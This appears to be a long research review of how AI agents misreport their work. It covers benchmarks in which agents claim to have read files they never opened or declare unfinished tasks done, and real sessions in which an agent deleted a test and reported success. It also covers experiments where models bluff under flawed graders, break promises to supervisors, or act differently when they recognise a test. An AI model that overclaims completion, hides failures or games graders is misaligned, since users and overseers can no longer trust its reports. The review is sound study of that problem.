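Nothing prevents the agent from finishing. The tools work, all the files are there, and even the largest collection fills 76% of the smallest context window (the amount of text a model can process at once) among the eight proprietary models. The prompts are neutral and ask the agent to explain how it scoped its review.

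Smyth and colleagues ran twelve models twenty times on each scenario. The eight proprietary models ran in their makers' command-line tools, and the four open-weight models, whose parameters are public, ran in Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code scenarios, which left 1,140 runs.

The rule for whether an agent has "touched" a file is lenient. A program lists every line that occurs in only one file of the collection. The agent has touched a file if the output of its tools included at least one of that file's unique lines, whether it opened the file, searched it or printed it in bulk. Reading by subagents (helper agents that the main agent can start) also counts, but seeing only a file's name does not.

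Runs that touched every file form one category. For the rest, a judge (Claude Opus 4.8) received the agent's final message, any saved report and the list of touched and untouched files, and chose among three other verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All files touched | At least one unique line of every file reached the agent | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
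| Admission | Some files untouched, and the agent disclosed that its coverage was incomplete | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Omission | Some files untouched, and the agent did not disclose it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Explicit overclaim | Some files untouched, and the agent claimed to have read everything | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

Agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs (67.9%). Smyth and colleagues call an incomplete run misleading if it ended in an omission or an explicit overclaim. By that definition, 80.4% of the incomplete runs were misleading, as 52.8% ended in an overclaim and 27.5% in an omission.

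The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna, but the models misled in different ways. Claude Opus 5 admitted the gap in 25 of its 61 incomplete reviews and falsely claimed full coverage in the other 36. Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete reviews but did not mention the gap in another 54. It has the best record of the twelve models if only explicit false claims count, but ranks fifth if omissions count too.

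Agents claimed a complete review about as often in runs where they read less than a tenth of the text as in runs where they read nearly all of it. Even among the runs where agents touched every file, 17.8% covered less than half of the lines.

### What the unread files contained

Each scenario contains one to four planted defects, such as a billing service that stores full payment-card numbers or a backup job that reports success while failing. Before the main runs, the researchers checked that a model could find each defect when given only the relevant files. Across all runs, agents missed half of the defects.

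Runs with an explicit overclaim missed 58.2% of defects, about 1.8 times the rate of runs that touched every file. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had read in full and only 1.8% of the others, so they missed defects mostly because they had not read all the evidence, not because they made a false claim. The comparison between runs also pools scenarios of unequal difficulty.

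Runs that admitted a gap missed the highest share of defects (76.8%), but their users knew that the review was partial. The misleading runs, whose users did not know this, account for 993 of the 1,702 missed defects.

### Is selective reading a fault?

The best way to review a project is sometimes to read only part of it. An engineer looking for security faults might read only the payment code, and an agent that does the same may have done its job well.

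Smyth and colleagues accept this and built their rules around it. A search that returns one distinctive line from a file counts as touching it, and reading a touched file shallowly never makes a run an overclaim. The judge gives that verdict only when the agent explicitly claims full reading, the claim is false for at least one file, and no stated qualification excuses it. An agent that reads a third of the files and says so gets the verdict "admission".

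An agent may have a good reason to skip a file, but that doesn't justify claiming to have read it, so the objection doesn't hold for the 409 explicit overclaims. The 213 omissions are harder to judge, because some users wouldn't feel misled by an agent that searched selectively and simply reported its findings. But the prompts had asked how the agent scoped its review, so an agent that didn't mention skipped files failed to answer a direct request. These runs also missed more defects than the runs that touched every file. For readers who still think the omissions are acceptable, the benchmark's main result is 52.8% instead of 80.4%.

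### Requiring subagents

An agent with hundreds of files to read can divide them among subagents. Smyth and colleagues tested whether this helps by running three Claude and three GPT models on all five scenarios. The prompt required subagents in 600 runs and prohibited them in another 600.

With subagents, the average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, the share of defects found rose from 49.9% to 69.6%, and the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195. However, 93.8% of the 195 were misleading, compared with 80.7% of incomplete reviews without subagents. Explicit overclaims became less common among incomplete reviews, but omissions rose by more than overclaims fell.

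Across all runs, misleading reviews fell from 276 of 600 (46%) to 183 of 600 (about 31%) when subagents were required. However, reports on incomplete reviews were less likely to mention the gap. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose clearly for the Claude models, while for the GPT models it was already above 90%. This doesn't necessarily mean delegation makes agents less candid, because the reviews that stay incomplete with subagents may differ from those that subagents would have completed.

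The researchers warn against applying any of these rates to agent work in general. They used only five scenarios and developed them mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker. They also designed the collections to require thorough reading, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaims. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and if they report more honestly in that case, the true rates are higher.

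### Claims checked against the final state

OverclaimBench checks whether the agent did the reading, regardless of whether its conclusions are right. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, instead compared agents' claims with the system's final state. Advani calls it a "false success" when an agent claims success but the final state contradicts the claim.

The larger of Advani's two datasets comes from τ²-bench, which simulates customer-service conversations and checks the resulting database. It contains 9,876 runs by eight model families, and 1,730 of those runs failed. Advani sorted the failed runs by phrases in the agent's last message, counting phrases such as "successfully" or "all set" as a claim of success and phrases such as "I cannot" as an honest failure. Messages with both kinds of phrase, or neither, went into an ambiguous group. A truthful "your refund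 has been processed" could count as a claim of success even if the run failed on some other point, but human labels on 200 failed runs agreed with the automatic ones in 91.5% of cases.

In airline and retail tasks, 45–48% of failures were false successes, compared with 3% (15 of 442) in telecom tasks, where most of the other failed runs ended with the agent admitting failure. In telecom tasks, the simulated user can also inspect the state of the system, so a false claim is easier to catch. Advani suggests that independent checking may reduce false successes but does not claim to have shown this, because τ²-bench has only one domain of this kind. The rate also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking.

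Advani's second dataset doesn't require interpreting language, because it uses runs in which agents recorded "success" or "fail" in a database when they finished. The runs come from AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps for e-mail, payments, shopping and music. Of 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, 1,425 (75.8%) had recorded success. The figure excludes two of the four agent designs, because they always wrote "success" on finishing, and runs that stopped without writing anything. It is also weak evidence about current agents, because the models tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder) are several generations old.

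A user who has just read "done" most needs to know what share of completion claims are false. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) measured this share on 47 simulated cases based on real patient-advocacy work. In a typical case, the agent might have to find out which insurance plan pays for a walker, get a prescription and order the walker from a supplier. Fourteen models attempted each case three times, for a total of 1,974 runs. The agent missed at least one required outcome in 1,053 runs, and in 744 of those it closed the case itself with work still open.

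Reviewers who knew neither the model nor the result then labelled the final summaries. Of 717 summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 (32%) were false. In SWE-CoWork, Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly reported 31% of requirements as completed, a similar rate, though measured per requirement rather than per case.

In BABA-Bench, Claude Opus 5 was right 88% of the time when it claimed completion, compared with 30% for Claude Haiku 4.5. This rate depends on ability as well as honesty. Haiku achieved all outcomes in 13.5% of its runs, against 81.6% for Opus, so a claim of completion from Haiku was much more likely to be false to begin with.

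The 32% depends on some difficult judgments. The first two reviewers agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and other reviewers settled the disputes. Another 34% of summaries mixed finished and unfinished work, and Vasudevan and colleagues left them out of the count. They also judged completion by outcomes alone. Of the 921 runs that achieved every outcome, 254 broke a procedural rule, most often by acting without required permission. If following the rules is one of the requirements, some of the completion claims they counted as true were false.

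Agents' false reports seem mostly to overstate what was completed. In AgentSWE, where agents build or improve other agents, Wang and colleagues found nine final reports that conflicted with the agent's own record, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the record. Six of the nine false reports concerned newly built agents, and in four of those the builder vouched for code that had never run in its final form. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an admission of unfinished work deserves more trust than a claim of finished work.

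### Sessions with real developers

Benchmark designers choose tasks that show differences between models, so everyday work may be easier than benchmark tasks. The main evidence on everyday work comes from SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents in their own repositories.

Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined about 8,600 sessions, some from SWE-chat and some from the coding work of Transluce, the research organisation that published the analysis. A judge looked for "overselling", which includes declaring incomplete tasks done, overstating certainty and concealing errors. In one example, an agent converting a set of tests deleted one it couldn't convert, then reported the tests as converted.

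The judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of 3,627 Transluce sessions. Overselling counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code straight into production. Zhang's team refined the instructions to avoid false alarms in severe cases, so the judge probably missed some borderline ones.

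Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found a much higher rate in the same collection using a much lower threshold. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, they found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of 435 reports (37.2%), and three or more in 57 of them. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went beyond what the record established, but not merely because a test was absent. To get the reports, they drew 500 SWE-chat sessions at random, took one report from each where they could, and kept those that described work. One author checked every report against the conversation and tool records, and another verified the result.

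This definition covers small errors, such as a wrong file count, as well as false completion claims. To learn which kinds of error occur, Yang and colleagues classified 339 other claims that users challenged and that agents then admitted were wrong or unsupported. A claim could fall into more than one group.

| What was wrong with the claim | Share of 339 claims |
|---|---|
| It overstated what the work achieved | 69.3% |
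| It misreported an action, a quantity or the result of a check | 13.3% |
| It gave an unsupported cause or an incorrect technical rule | 12.4% |
| It credited work or evidence to the wrong source, component or version | 8.3% |

In the largest subtype within the first group, with 110 claims, the agent reported complete or correct work although a required part was missing. This subtype is the closest to a false completion claim. In another 71 cases, the agent promised behaviour under a condition that the code did not handle. In 56, it treated an intermediate result, such as a successful edit or a limited test, as proof that a feature worked.

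Many of these reports were accurate about much of the work. One agent merged changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had uploaded the result to the wrong branch, so the work never reached the developer's pull request (the formal proposal to add the changes). Checking only the test results would not have revealed the mistake.

Correcting such errors took a median of three more user turns and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time. The classified claims include only those that users noticed and agents conceded, so unnoticed errors may be distributed differently.

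### How little the reports mention

A report can also leave a user uninformed without making a false claim. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) matched statements in final reports with logged actions for 5,115 SWE-chat sessions. The average report referred to 9.4% of the agent's actions. The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report made four claims.

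The unmentioned 90.6% differs from the omissions in OverclaimBench. Most users don't want a list of every file an agent opened, and a short report on finished work may still include everything important. *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026) tests more directly whether a report contains enough information to answer questions about the state of the task.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's results on plans are more relevant to partial completion. On average, agents never carried out 27.7% of the steps they had planned. An agent's report tended to follow the log when the agent kept to its plan, but the further the work departed from the plan, the more the sequence in the report resembled the plan rather than the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich caution that this finding concerns the order and type of actions and doesn't show that the reported outcomes were false.

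They also calculated that 35.3% of the claims in the reports had no support in the log, but they draw no conclusions from that figure. When they checked 99 of the judge's verdicts by hand, agreement was poor (a kappa of 0.185). The judge had accepted 67% of the claims and the human coder 36%. The 35.3% is close to the 37.2% that Yang and colleagues found only by coincidence, because their figure is a share of reports rather than claims.

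### Developers' own figures

AI companies publish safety test results for new models in system cards, and some now cover whether agents overstate what they completed. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic.

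Digital Applied (2026) describes an evaluation from Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5, in which models had to summarise a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8.

In OverclaimBench, the same Fable 5 gave misleading reports on 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews, or 75%. The two evaluations probably measure different skills. In Anthropic's evaluation, a failing test shows the model that something is wrong, and the model only has to report it. Nothing in an OverclaimBench run alerts the agent to a file it hasn't opened, so it has to compare what it read with what it should have read. A low rate of misreporting visible failures is therefore poor evidence that an agent will report gaps that nothing alerts it to.

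Public evidence is thinner for the newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) relays a report in The New Stack that GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to hide coding failures in OpenAI's tests. Owen points out that the headline omits the comparison model. Without that model's rate, the increase could be from 1% to 2% or from 20% to 40%. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI reported about half as many flags for higher-severity misaligned behaviour for the earlier GPT-6 Astra as for Sol, but that category is much broader than false reports.

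Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, a guide for developers, includes instructions for cases where the model ends its turn before the work is done, and for its final reports. This shows that the company regards both as practical problems, but the guide does not measure how often they occur. Anthropic also described the preceding model in the Mythos series, Mythos 5.1, as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. That finding concerned instructions to assert claims the model knew to be false, so it is not direct evidence about agents that misreport their work unprompted.

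Companies' tests are also less reliable if models can recognise them. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites Anthropic's finding that in 43% of audit transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let that affect a substantive choice. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model. cheema complains that the card gives little indication of the effect's size or direction, so nobody can correct an honesty score for it.

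### How rates of 2% and 80% can both be right

If an agent leaves 2.5% of its tasks incomplete and gives a misleading report on 80% of those, it misleads its users in 2% of all runs. Its rate of misleading reports could therefore be given as 80% or 2%, depending on whether it is calculated over incomplete runs or all runs. To make the main measurements easier to compare, the last column of the table gives them as shares of all runs, sessions or reports.

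| Measurement | What counts as false | Main rate | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Overclaim or omission | 80.4% of 774 incomplete runs | 54.6% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Explicit overclaim only | 52.8% of 774 incomplete runs | 35.9% |
| Advani, airline and retail | Claim of success after a failure | 45–48% of 1,288 failed runs | 10.3% |
| Advani, telecom | Claim of success after a failure | 3% of 442 failed runs | 0.4% |
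| Vasudevan and colleagues | Clear completion claim with an outcome missing | 32% of 717 completion claims | 12% |
| Yang and colleagues, SWE-chat | Any unfaithful claim | 37.2% of 435 reports | 37.2% |
| Zhang, SWE-chat | Severe overselling | 1.8% of 4,788 sessions | 1.8% |

The denominator explains part of the gap, but rates over all runs still range from 0.4% to 54.6%. The two SWE-chat rows show the effect of the severity threshold most clearly, because both samples come from the same collection. Counting any unfaithful claim gives a rate about twenty times as high as counting only severe overselling. Detection methods also differ. Yang and colleagues read the records themselves, whereas Zhang relied on a judge, and judges can miss many unfaithful claims. When Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and transcripts with a one-line request to find unfaithful claims, it found 60%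 of those they had identified.

Task difficulty matters mainly because it determines how many runs are incomplete. Agents left 67.9% of OverclaimBench reviews incomplete but failed only 22% of airline and retail tasks. Harder tasks don't necessarily make agents less honest about failure. In AppWorld, the share of failures that agents recorded as successes fell from 88.2% on the easiest tasks to 70.1% on the hardest. Yang and colleagues note that SWE-chat can miss sessions whose results the developer abandoned, so real sessions may also look better than they should.

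The same conversion shows how far a user can trust a completion claim. Let m be the share of runs that are incomplete and u the chance that an incomplete run ends in a completion claim, and suppose that every complete run ends in one. The chance that a completion claim is false is then

mu / (mu + 1 − m).

With Advani's airline and retail figures, m is 0.22 and u is 0.47, so about 12% of completion claims are false. If the agent failed only 5% of tasks and u stayed the same, 2.4% would be false. If it failed as often as agents left OverclaimBench reviews incomplete, 50% would be. The rate of false completion claims can therefore fall simply because agents finish more of their work. To find out whether agents have become more honest about unfinished work, evaluators have to look at incomplete runs separately.

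## Why agents report unmet requirements as met

An agent that wrongly marks a requirement as met may have skipped the check, misread the result or left out a failure it had seen. To tell these apart, an evaluator needs a record of what the evidence showed about each requirement and what the agent concluded from it. *When Is Enough Not Enough?* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a record, the Epistemic Ledger, for search agents, which answer questions by running web searches and reading the results over many steps.

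### How the Epistemic Ledger works

The questions have several conditions that the answer must satisfy together. An evaluator, the language model gpt-oss-120b, splits each question into these requirements and goes through the agent's transcript step by step. For every candidate answer and every requirement, it keeps two entries:

- The evidence entry is "satisfied", "refuted" or "unknown", depending on the search results so far.
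- The belief entry is "affirm", "deny" or "unaddressed", depending on what the agent has written in its reasoning.

A new candidate starts as unknown and unaddressed on every requirement. After each search, the evaluator updates the evidence from the results, then updates the belief from the agent's next piece of reasoning. It also records which candidate the agent is pursuing.

One question asks for a rabbi who had served two congregations by August 3, 2024: Keneseth Israel in Philadelphia and Beth Israel in West Hartford, Connecticut. The evaluator lists four requirements: the person is a rabbi, worked for Keneseth Israel, worked for Beth Israel, and held both positions by that date. One agent proceeded as follows:

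1. It searched for the rabbis of both congregations. The results named several Keneseth Israel rabbis and described Stephen Fuchs as senior rabbi of Beth Israel from 1997 to 2011. For Fuchs, this satisfies the requirements of being a rabbi and having worked for Beth Israel. Whether Fuchs worked for Keneseth Israel is still unknown.
2. It searched for Fuchs together with Keneseth Israel. The results contained both names, in one case because Fuchs had officiated at a wedding, but none showed that Fuchs had worked there. The evidence is still unknown.
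3. It repeated the search in almost the same words and got the same results.
4. After another search of the same kind, it answered "Rabbi Stephen Lewis Fuchs". The final ledger records its belief that Fuchs served Keneseth Israel, so the belief entry is "affirm" although no evidence supports it.

The correct answer is Abraham J. Feldman, who worked for Keneseth Israel from 1920 to 1925 and then for Beth Israel until 1968.

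### Four failure patterns

Ko and colleagues define four ways in which an agent can stop with a requirement unresolved.

| Pattern | Evidence | Belief | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | unknown | affirm | The agent takes the requirement as met without evidence. |
| Overlooked refutation | refuted | affirm or unaddressed | The results contradict the requirement, and the agent doesn't reject the candidate. |
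| Premature exit | unknown | unaddressed | The agent answers without ever considering the requirement. |
| Stagnation | unknown for at least one requirement | any | The ledger doesn't change over the last three steps, usually because the agent keeps repeating similar searches. |

The claim that Fuchs worked for Keneseth Israel is a bare assertion, and the repeated searches before it look like stagnation. A run can show several patterns at once, so the patterns' rates can't be added together to get a total.

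Ko and colleagues tested search agents on 215 questions, each with at least three independent requirements. They call an answer underverified if the evidence shows that it fails at least one requirement or leaves unknown whether it meets it. The table compares Tongyi DeepResearch, which its developers trained with reinforcement learning for long searches, with two models that simply alternate between reasoning and tool calls (ReAct).

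| Agent | Correct | Underverified | Stagnation | Premature exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 56.7% | 52.1% | 40% | 33% |
| ReAct, gpt-oss-20b | 36.3% | 62.8% | 34% | 55% |
| ReAct, gpt-oss-120b | 39.1% | 76.3% | 56% | 60% |

Tongyi DeepResearch had fewer premature exits than the smaller ReAct agent but more bare assertions (20% versus 7%). Ko and colleagues suggest that longer searches touch on more of the requirements, but that the agent still settles on an answer before it has enough evidence. Overlooked refutation was less common, at 10% for the larger ReAct agent, so most of that agent's failures came from not obtaining evidence rather than ignoring it.

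Among three agents, bare assertions and premature exits were rarer in those trained with more intensive reinforcement learning, while overlooked refutations were more common. This comparison can't isolate the effect of training, because the agents also use different underlying models, with 7, 8 and 30 billion parameters.

Human annotators looked at 30 answers and agreed with 93% of the evaluator's verdicts on whether an answer was underverified. They saw only runs with fewer than six tool calls and did not assess the belief entries. The overall rates of underverified answers are therefore better supported than the split among the four patterns.

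### Correct answers without evidence

An answer can be correct and still underverified. If the agent had found only that Feldman worked for Beth Israel and had guessed the rest, its answer would have been right, but the requirement about Keneseth Israel would have remained unknown. Tongyi DeepResearch gave correct but underverified answers on 19.1% of questions, which is about a third of its correct answers. The larger ReAct model was correct slightly more often than the smaller one but had evidence for all the requirements less often, perhaps because it is better at guessing plausible answers.

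An underverified answer can still be correct, so the rate of underverified answers is not a rate of false claims. The scoring rules for per-requirement reports compare each mark with the true state of the work, so an agent that guesses "met" and happens to be right gets full credit. A user who sees only the report can't tell that guess from a "met" that the agent tested, and the guess is more likely than the tested mark to be wrong next time.

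Ko and colleagues reviewed 37 answers that the ledger listed as fully verified but that didn't match the answer key. In 24 cases, the answer was correct and the key was incomplete. Of the other 13, six involved reasoning errors, five relied on unreliable or outdated sources, and two were mistakes by the evaluator.

### Three cases that look alike in a report

The ledger compares the evidence with the agent's belief, but a user sees neither. Suppose the agent in the password reset example reports that the reset link works only once (requirement 5), when it works repeatedly. The user would read the same report whether the agent never tried the link twice, ran a test that showed the fault but misread the output as a pass, or recognised the fault and left it out.

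| Case | What the transcript contains | What would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Never checked | No test or result that bears on the requirement | A search of the transcript for relevant tool output |
| Checked and misread | Contrary evidence, which the agent treats as a success | Reasoning that misinterprets the result, and fewer errors when the tool labels the failure clearly |
| Contrary evidence withheld | Contrary evidence, which the agent recognises | Reasoning that acknowledges the failure before the report, and false reports that persist when the failure is explicit |

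A missing check is the easiest case to establish because the transcript alone is enough. OverclaimBench does this by comparing an agent's claims with the files the agent received. The other two cases, missing a contrary result and ignoring it, are hard to tell apart when the agent's reasoning doesn't mention the result. The ledger would record both as an overlooked refutation.

One way to separate them is to vary how clearly a tool signals that something went wrong. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced a model, mainly gemini-2.5-flash, to look up a value with a tool that always returned something unusable. They called a response dishonest if it presented a value that the tool's output could not support, or if it declined to answer and gave a false reason. Passing on a garbled value as the answer also counted, so the label doesn't imply intent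 to deceive.

When the tool's output had the status "error", the model gave no dishonest responses under a prompt typical of deployed agents. When the status was "ok" but the value was unusable, the rate of dishonest responses was 45.3% for redacted values, 23.3% for corrupted values and 3.5% for truncated output. An agent that tended to hide failures should have hidden the clearly labelled ones too, so the model more likely misread these outputs than hid the failures.

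The model could recognise most of these failures when it had to check for them. When Sethi and colleagues added one sentence requiring it to state whether the retrieval had succeeded before answering, the overall dishonest rate fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. "Misread" may therefore often mean that the model never considered whether the result was usable.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) found a similar difference with six models on multi-step tasks. Agents treated a tool result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, in 58.8% of trials where the tool returned a plausible but wrong value, and in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault. The last figure includes some real errors, because the simulated systems also produce errors of their own. Some of the wrong values that agents missed weren't misreadings, because an agent often can't know that a correctly formatted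 number is wrong. Reasoning models, which deliberate before they act, noticed problems about 9 percentage points less often than ordinary models from the same family.

To study withheld evidence, researchers have to rule out that the agent missed the failure. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) does this with 100 tasks in which the failure is explicit, such as a missing attachment or a denied permission. Every model receives the same tool output, so differences between their reports can't come from that output. Some prompts also press the model to answer anyway or to conceal the failure.

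Ryan Greenblatt describes an agent that seems to have withheld evidence of a failure during everyday work. The example comes from *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 Redwood Research essay based mainly on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The agent ran a script to set up new machines, and the script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent reported that the task was done. When Greenblatt later asked why the machines didn't work, the agent immediately explained that the script had failed.

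Greenblatt reports that agents typically admit unfinished work when asked whether they completed all the instructions. This shows that the model could find the gap in the transcript, but it may have noticed it only because the question prompted it to look again. Greenblatt also considers it unclear whether the model was aware of the gap when it wrote the report, and doubts that its later explanations reveal much more than another model could learn from the same transcript.

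### Graders that reward apparent success

Greenblatt calls the general tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects that the main cause is reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to grade. If a grader can't detect skipped work, an agent may get more reward by skipping a part where it might visibly fail and not mentioning the omission. Greenblatt offers this as a guess based on experience, not a tested result.

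Smyth and colleagues propose the same mechanism for the false claims in OverclaimBench. They add that a grader may score a report that claims full coverage higher than one that admits a gap, so training would penalise honesty. They cite research showing that human raters see assertive answers as more factual, and that training on human feedback can make models more convincing without making them more correct. They did not test whether this mechanism caused the false claims they measured. They say OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI could see how it had trained the model, but its explanation does not come from a controlled experiment.

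In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) ran such an experiment on small models. In one task, a model decides whether a Python function is correct. If it answers "correct", it earns b points and nobody checks. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the function fails, and it earns r points only if a checker confirms the failure. When the function is buggy, answering "correct" is a bluff that always earns b points, while an honest attempt to find a failing input succeeds with probability p and so earns pr points on average.

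The training algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose k of n answers are bluffs and the rest are honest attempts. The average reward is (kb + (n − k)pr)/n, so on average a bluff scores above or below the group by

((n − k)/n) × (b − pr),

and an honest attempt by (k/n) × (pr − b). Training therefore favours the bluff whenever b is greater than pr. If a model can demonstrate a real fault 70% of the time and an unchecked "correct" earns one point, a confirmed fault has to earn more than 1.43 points.

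Bottman and Oblomkov tested this threshold in seven conditions involving code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run with pr above b ended in collapse, which they defined as giving the honest verdict in at most 20% of the cases where the bluff would be false. In six of the seven conditions, runs far enough below the threshold did collapse. Some models just below it recovered because the checker rewarded only valid attempts and the models got better at producing them.

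To confirm the checker's role, the researchers replaced it with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, with the same average reward at the start. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, every lottery run collapsed. Five of the runs with a real checker recovered from an early fall and gave the honest verdict in at least 60% of these cases at the end.

The collapsed models still distinguished true from false internally. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on one of the logic tasks. In ten collapsed models, the probe still ranked a random true case above a random false one 92–99% of the time. However, the scores of the false cases had shifted so far that the probe's original cutoff classified most of them as true. This doesn't quite show that the models "knew" their answers were false.

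This is the most direct evidence that rewarding unchecked claims can teach a model to make false ones. But the models had only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, the tasks were narrow, and the researchers built the flaw into the reward on purpose. The results don't show how often the graders that AI companies use have the same flaw.

### Do models act on what they think the grader wants?

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested a much larger model in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which a grader rewards completing the task and company leaders want honesty, and another copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete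 only with a certain editing tool, which it had to promise a supervisor not to use.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. Without invented documents, it broke the promise at close to the 87% rate. A second test, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying a regulatory report, showed the same widening gap. In one transcript from the promise test, the late version described its plan as deception in its reasoning before carrying it out. This kind of evidence helps distinguish withholding from misreading.

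Højmark and colleagues tested promises and falsified records, not completion reports, and they used unreleased model versions. Their results make it plausible that more reinforcement learning strengthens the habit of reporting whatever seems likely to earn a reward, but they don't establish that this habit caused the false completion claims in the benchmarks.

### When "done" was always true in training

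A model could also learn to make false completion claims without ever being rewarded for one. If its training tasks are easy enough that it always finishes them, its reports of completion are always true. A model that reports completion because it finished the work then gets the same reward as one that simply reports completion at the end. The two behave differently only on harder tasks, where finishing takes much more work than claiming to have finished.

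Smyth and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns the wrong goal because that goal coincided with the right one in training. Højmark and colleagues cite a well-known example in which an agent learned to run to the right through a game level instead of collecting the coin that earned the reward.

Smyth and colleagues did not test this explanation for completion claims. Bottman and Oblomkov's code experiment supports part of it, because rewarding a model for saying "correct" about correct programs also made it say "correct" about buggy ones. In one setting where honesty earned more reward than bluffing, a model trained on both correct and buggy programs identified only 26% of new buggy programs after ten steps, compared with 92% for a model trained only on buggy programs. Each figure comes from a single run. The model trained on both later began to recover because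 its training still rewarded it for finding bugs. Training in which every claim is true would provide no such correction, though extending the result that far is speculative.

Developers could test the two explanations against their own training records. If graders are at fault, the records should contain false completion claims that earned high rewards. If the claims were always true in training, the records should contain hardly any false ones, and false claims should begin to appear when the tasks get harder.

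### One reward for a whole run

Reinforcement learning often gives a single reward for an entire run. An agent that meets nine requirements and falsely reports meeting a tenth may still earn a high reward, and training then reinforces the false claim along with the good work. Smyth and colleagues point out that a single reward favours false claims only if runs containing them tend to score well, so this explanation depends on a grader that misses or tolerates them.

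Giving the grader more evidence is a different remedy from rewarding parts of a run separately, because a grader can read the whole transcript, notice a false claim and still give the run a single score. Smyth and colleagues present the single reward as a possible contributing cause, but they have no experiment that isolates its effect. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks with the same grader and give only one of them a separate reward for the accuracy of its report.

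### Why agents stop early

Some explanations account for why an agent leaves work unfinished, but not for why it reports that work as done. Greenblatt noticed that Claude Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before it ran out of context, and suspects that training penalised long runs or cut them off. Smyth and colleagues cite controlled studies in which training on short tasks led agents to stop early even when they had more steps available.

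Product changes can have a similar effect. In April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a director in AMD's AI group, published an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded that the tool had become "lazy". Anthropic attributed the problem to several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise (Fortune, 2026). Making a model more concise might also remove caveats from its final report, but Anthropic's explanation concerned the quality of the work.

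## Progress reports while the work is under way

Many agents decide for themselves when to stop, so a wrong statement about progress can end a task early or keep it running after the work is finished. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, September 2026) examined how 17 widely used agent frameworks determine whether the harness calls the model again after each reply. Thirteen use a signal from the model, three use the framework's own record of the task or a limit on steps, and one has documentation that doesn't say how a run normally ends. The study chose frameworks for variety rather than at random, so the count shows only that relying on a signal from the model is common.

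Agent frameworks use different signals to decide that a run is over. CAMEL stops when the model writes a set phrase, and smolagents stops when the model calls a "final answer" tool. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agent kits stop when a reply contains no tool call, so an agent that pauses to explain what it has done so far is treated as finished. OpenHands records such a run as "finished", although it has a separate status for runs that are stuck.

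In one telecom task that required a data speed of at least 200 megabits per second, a GPT model sent its stop signal when the phone's speed was 27.5. The framework ended the run with the problem unsolved.

### An early measurement on phone apps

In *Latent State Estimation Helps UI Agents to Reason*, Bishop, Li and colleagues (2024) had an agent operate Android apps from text descriptions of the screen. At each step, they used separate prompts to have the model, Google's PaLM 2, summarise what it had accomplished and say whether the task was complete. Human annotators checked the answers on 40 tasks and judged 87.4% of the progress summaries and 97.3% of the completion estimates correct.

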